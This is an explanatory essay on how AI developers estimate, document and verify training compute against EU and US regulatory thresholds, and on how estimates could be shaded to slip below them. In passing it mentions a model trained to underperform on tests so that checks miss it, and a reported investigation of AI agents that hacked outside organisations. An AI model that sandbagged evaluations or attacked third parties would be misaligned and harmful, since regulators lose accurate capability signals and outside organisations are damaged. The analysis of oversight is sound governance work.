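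The first step has to use an upper bound on compute rather than a best guess, because a model that passes it gets no further examination. In OIML's example of a screening test for the steroid nandrolone in food-producing animals, the laboratory instead sends a sample for confirmation only from 2.37 micrograms per litre, when it is 95% sure that the sample exceeds the legal limit of 2.00. This reduces false alarms for farmers but lets through some samples that are over the limit. A compute screen built this way would miss the borderline models that the later steps are meant to resolve.

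Estimates can also become more precise over time. Erben and colleagues propose following the initial notification with a more detailed one after training and another when the model is final. An early forecast with a 30% error is then tolerable because a better figure will replace it. A developer that forecasts 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could file a short provisional notice and withdraw it if the final figure is clearly lower.

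### Cost and compute as backstops for each other

Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, and exceeding either would trigger the duties. If error or fraud kept a model under one threshold, it could still exceed the other. For instance, a developer that buys services from an outside company may not know how much compute was used, but it has an invoice for the cost. Conversely, different chips can use different amounts of power for the same calculations, which affects the cost but not the compute.

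A rule that covers models exceeding either a compute threshold or a cost threshold is less likely to miss a model because of an underestimate than a rule that requires both. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act required both. Suppose each measure has a 10% chance of wrongly placing a model below its threshold, and the errors are independent. Among models that actually exceed both thresholds, the either-or rule misses 1%, while the rule that requires both misses 19%. However, the either-or rule also covers more models needlessly, because a single overestimate is enough to trigger it.

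Errors in compute and cost estimates often aren't independent. A developer that leaves a month of reinforcement learning out of its chip-hours underestimates both its compute and its cost at cloud prices. A cost threshold can catch what a compute threshold misses only if the cost comes from different records, such as invoices and payments. Casper and colleagues call the cost of bought services unambiguous. That is reasonable for services from an outside supplier, but not for a developer's own chips or a deal with an affiliate.

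Erben and colleagues see little benefit in cost thresholds, partly because it is unclear which costs to include and partly because the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. Their objections are strongest against replacing compute thresholds with cost thresholds. A threshold on payments to outside suppliers could supplement a compute threshold by covering bought data and outsourced training, where compute estimates are weakest. It would avoid much of the ambiguity about which costs to include, though lawmakers would still have to update the amount.

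### Is measurement error the main problem?

Even if training compute were measured exactly, a threshold would still misclassify many models, because compute is an imperfect guide to what they can do. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when answering, which doesn't count as training compute.

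Similarly, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. In both cases, the compute that produced a large gain in ability would fall within the Commission's 30% margin. Even if a regulator halved the margin, it would still have trouble using compute to distinguish the models before this training from the models after it.

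Epoch AI tried to infer training compute from test scores, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This suggests that models of similar ability can easily differ twofold in compute. If 2.2 is treated as a typical error, adding an independent measurement error of 30% raises it only to about 2.3. The calculation is crude, since the known compute figures contain errors of their own, but it suggests that the loose relationship between compute and capability matters far more than the permitted measurement error.

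The weakness also grows over time. Newer models need less compute to reach the same capability, so a threshold that was right for one year's models will miss equally capable ones later. This trend doesn't make a given method of measuring compute less accurate. Epoch AI adds that tools such as web search and coding environments improve what a model can do without further training. It still considers compute useful for identifying which models deserve scrutiny, because the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear among the models with the most compute.

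The choice of what to count affects both problems. The Commission's total excludes the training of teacher models and of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, although Epoch AI considers both important sources of capability. A developer could estimate that total to within 1% and still leave out much of the compute that made its model good. Counting more activities might make the total a better guide to capability but harder to estimate, especially if another company trained the teacher. It would be reasonable to accept a somewhat larger error in order to include an important activity.

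Regular updates can help with the drift. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. Erben and colleagues discuss a more automatic option, which is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of this kind would capture 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028, while the number passing a fixed threshold would keep growing.

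But a moving threshold would make estimation errors more important. Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. If the true figure were 30% lower, the threshold should be 3.5 × 10²⁵, and every model between the two would wrongly fall below it because of an error in the Grok 4 estimate. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading developers could time or shape their disclosures to influence the threshold. A regulator could limit both problems by basing the threshold on the trend across several large models and fixing the resulting number for a set period.

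## How can estimates be documented, checked and kept honest?

A developer can lower a compute estimate without stating anything false, because most uncertain inputs have several defensible values. Utilisation gives the most latitude. Suppose a company trains a model for 7 million chip-hours on H100s in a 16-bit format. At 45% of peak speed, the run used 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. At 38%, it used 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold. If the company never measured its utilisation, it can defend the lower estimate by citing the 38% that Meta reported for part of Llama's pre-training.

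When a threshold is based on cost, a developer can pick the lowest defensible price per chip-hour. It can also calculate compute by both methods and report the lower result, changing method from one model to the next. The two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so always reporting the lower result puts its estimates about 15% below the geometric mean of the two. A developer can also leave out a component, such as data from a closed model, by calling it unknowable.

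The effects of these small choices multiply. Three choices that each lower the total by 10% together lower it by 27%. The true figure is then 37% above the reported one, outside the Commission's 30% margin, and a reviewer who sees only the total can't tell why. The developer therefore has to write down its choices, preferably before it knows which ones would keep the model under the threshold.

### An itemised report

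Casper and colleagues would require an auditable report with a separate entry for each activity in data curation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. They compare it to the records that companies send to financial regulators. Such reports help officials spot problems, and having to write them makes companies check their own work.

They suggest six lines for each entry. The sample below is for a purchased batch of synthetic data, and all its figures are invented.

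| What the developer reports | Sample entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| The activity and its purpose | Bought worked solutions to mathematics problems from a closed model, to improve the new model's reasoning |
| Whether it relied on open resources, with evidence if necessary | The problems came from a free public collection. The solutions came from a paid service, so their compute counts. |
| Whether it served only to reduce risk, with evidence if necessary | No |
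| The reasons and evidence for any estimates | Invoices list 500 billion generated tokens, including hidden reasoning and rejected answers, and 100 billion prompt tokens. The seller refused in writing to disclose its model's size. Its speed and price suggest 50–200 billion active parameters, and the estimate uses 100 billion. |
| The calculation | Compute: 2 × 10¹¹ parameters × (6 × 10¹¹) tokens, where the 2 is operations per parameter. Cost: 500 billion tokens at $2 per million, plus 100 billion at $0.50 per million. |
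| The final compute and cost | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP; $1.05 million |

The developer has to show that it asked about the seller's model and explain the figure it used instead, because calling the model unknowable isn't enough. An auditor can check the invoices and the seller's letter, and use the price to set an upper limit on the compute. At the chip prices assumed in the earlier example, $1.05 million buys at most about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so the estimate is plausible. Even with 200 billion active parameters, the batch would come to only 2.4% of the EU threshold, so the figure needs no further debate.

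The exemption for risk reduction is easier to abuse. Casper and colleagues would apply it to work such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, but they acknowledge that developers can present ordinary improvements as safety work. They would therefore require a rigorous justification that the work did not improve the model's capabilities.

Two additions to the six lines would make the report more useful. One is a range for each estimate, which a regulator needs to work out how uncertain the total is. The other is a disclosure of any change in method. A developer would gain little by switching methods if it had to name the one it used for its previous model and give the result under both.

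### What the EU requires

The European Commission expects a notification to give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, describe the method, and document assumptions and uncertainties.

More detailed entries appear in the *Model Documentation Form*, which belongs to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code's transparency chapter dates from 10 July 2025, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The compute entry is for the "measured or estimated amount of computation used for training", so the form explicitly accepts estimates. A separate entry describes the method. The required precision depends on who receives the information:

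| Entry | For the Commission's AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, at least one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Size of the model | Total parameters, at least two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure |
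| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures |

A national authority learns little about a borderline model from an order of magnitude, since 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP both round to 10²⁵. The AI Office gets most of what it needs to compare the two methods of estimation, but the form has no entry for utilisation, and it covers total parameters but not active ones. Using total parameters would make the architecture-based estimate for Reflection's model Beam 21 times too high. An entry of 2 × 10⁵ chip-days could also have been rounded from anything between 150,000 and 250,000.

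*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben and colleagues, lists documents that would fill these gaps. They cover the chips assigned to each training phase, the measured utilisation and the share of active parameters. The AI Office could request these details separately.

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code. The Commission expects those that don't sign to show compliance in another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. It warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission may reduce a fine for a provider that has carried out its commitments under the Code.

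### Checking a declared figure

The easiest check is to compare the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, because the Commission can already demand the inputs to both. Erben and colleagues suggest adding an independent estimate from electricity use. Suppose a provider declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reports 12,000 megawatt-hours for a run on H100s. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.2 kilowatts, the reported electricity is enough for 10 million chip-hours. The chips would then have averaged only 22% of their peak speed. This is possible, but low enough that the Commission should ask for the measured figure.

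A developer that understates its chip-hours, token count and electricity use by the same proportion would pass all these comparisons, because every number comes from the developer. The energy figure may not be a separate measurement either. The *Model Documentation Form* lets providers that don't know their energy use estimate it from their computing resources, and the energy and compute figures will then agree even if both are wrong.

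Cloud companies are a source of records outside the developer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could keep records of large customers' computing and verify what the customers report. At a minimum, a cloud company has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think it could probably use these to tell whether a customer was training a large model and to work out how much compute the job used, which they call compute accounting.

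According to Erben and colleagues, chip-hours or data traffic alone give only an upper bound on the size of a training run, and a more precise figure requires combining several kinds of measurement. If the cloud company confirms that the customer used less than about 2.8 million H100-hours, the upper bound is enough to show that a 16-bit run didn't reach the EU threshold. Above that level, the regulator still needs to know the utilisation and which jobs contributed to the model. Cloud companies can't currently verify details such as the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data.

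This check would miss a developer that splits its training among several cloud companies, unless someone adds up the companies' records. It is also weaker for developers that own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud company. Heim and colleagues would give in-house computing divisions the same duties as outside suppliers, but the company would then be verifying its own claims.

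Jurisdiction is another obstacle for the EU, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The United States had started to build a reporting system for foreign customers of American cloud companies under Executive Order 14110, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary approach, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. A developer with something to hide won't ask, but if most of its competitors do, the regulator has a reason to look at it more closely.

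A regulator can also compare a model's test scores with its declared compute without seeing the developer's confidential information. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that are supposedly far below the threshold. It can't settle borderline cases, because Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the estimate from its model's test scores is 2 × 10²⁵, the gap is no larger than the method's usual error.

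The comparison would wrongly cast suspicion on developers that train unusually efficiently, and it would miss a model trained to do badly on the tests. It is therefore better for choosing which developers to question than for proving a figure false.

### Finding undeclared training runs

None of these checks helps much if the regulator doesn't know a model exists. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify customers that rent large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. This would miss companies that train on their own chips.

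To find those companies, a regulator could map large clusters from public announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity use. The regulator would need to choose the minimum cluster size carefully. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass the EU threshold in about three days. A cluster a tenth as large, which the order didn't require companies to report, would pass it in about a month.

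Employees can reveal why a developer chose a particular number, which technical checks can't. An engineer may know, for example, that measured utilisation was 45% when the company reported 38%. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Whistleblowing depends on someone knowing that a figure is false and being willing to report it.

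Chips that log their own activity could in principle reveal both false figures and hidden training runs. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available, and that a complete system would need governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers worldwide to cooperate.

### The burden and the secrets

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports add to the regulatory burden and create security risks when developers share sensitive information. Erben and colleagues would accept averages because the raw records can be enormous. A cluster of 100,000 chips that logs one reading per chip per minute for 90 days produces about 13 billion readings.

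A developer that submits averages could still keep the daily logs and let an auditor inspect a random sample of them. It could also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. A matching fingerprint would show that the log hadn't changed, but not that it was accurate when recorded.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because the most useful inputs, such as active parameters, token counts and utilisation by phase, are often the most sensitive. A competitor could learn a good deal from them about how a developer builds its models. The EU limits this exposure by keeping the information confidential and giving national authorities less precise figures. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office must also state why it wants the information and request only what it strictly needs.

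An independent auditor could reduce the exposure further by inspecting the records at the developer's premises and giving the regulator only the result and its uncertainty. The regulator would then have to trust the auditor, whom the developer would probably be paying. The expense and exposure aren't justified for a model far below a threshold.

### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

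The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team of that size can't recalculate every model's compute, so it will have to rely on providers' documents and closely inspect only a few.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August, mainly about other matters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers about cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for not responding.

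Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. No public dispute over a compute figure appears to have arisen by early December 2026, so it is still unclear how strictly the Commission will interpret "best judgement" or the 30% margin.

### Honest, careless and false estimates

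Suppose three developers each report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that used 1.1 × 10²⁵. The first measured everything it could, but a supplier later disclosed that the supplier's own model was much larger than expected. The second assumed 35% utilisation without checking its own logs, which showed 43%. The third had calculated 1.1 × 10²⁵ but reported the lower number. All three models are over the threshold, although the reported figures are within the 30% margin.

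The AI Act allows these developers to be treated differently. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This covers the second and third developers, but not the first if it corrects the figure and notifies the Commission promptly. The first developer must still meet the duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider failed to notify, the Commission considers that these duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if that was months earlier.

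The international accounting standard IAS 8 offers a workable test of whether a wrong estimate was honest or careless. A company that revises an estimate because of new information uses the new figure from then on. If it ignored reliable information that it had, or could reasonably have obtained, it made an error and must correct its past accounts. For compute, the test is whether the developer had the better number in its logs, or could have requested it, when it made the estimate. Dated documentation lets an honest developer prove that the better number wasn't available then.

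Penalties should rise with fault. American tax law usually adds 20% to an underpayment caused by negligence and 75% to one caused by fraud, but normally nothing if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. For a careless compute estimate, a modest fine and a requirement to use the high end of the range next time would be proportionate. Deliberate falsehoods call for much heavier penalties, partly because the Commission will miss many of them. If it detects one false estimate in ten, the fine has to be at least ten times what the developer gained to make lying unprofitable on average.

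Intent is hard to prove from a single estimate, but a series of estimates can provide evidence. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the true value. If errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, a developer's forecasts would be too low for five models in a row only about 3% of the time. An overoptimistic planning team could honestly produce the same pattern. The pattern would still justify an audit, and the developer should have corrected its method after the second or third miss.
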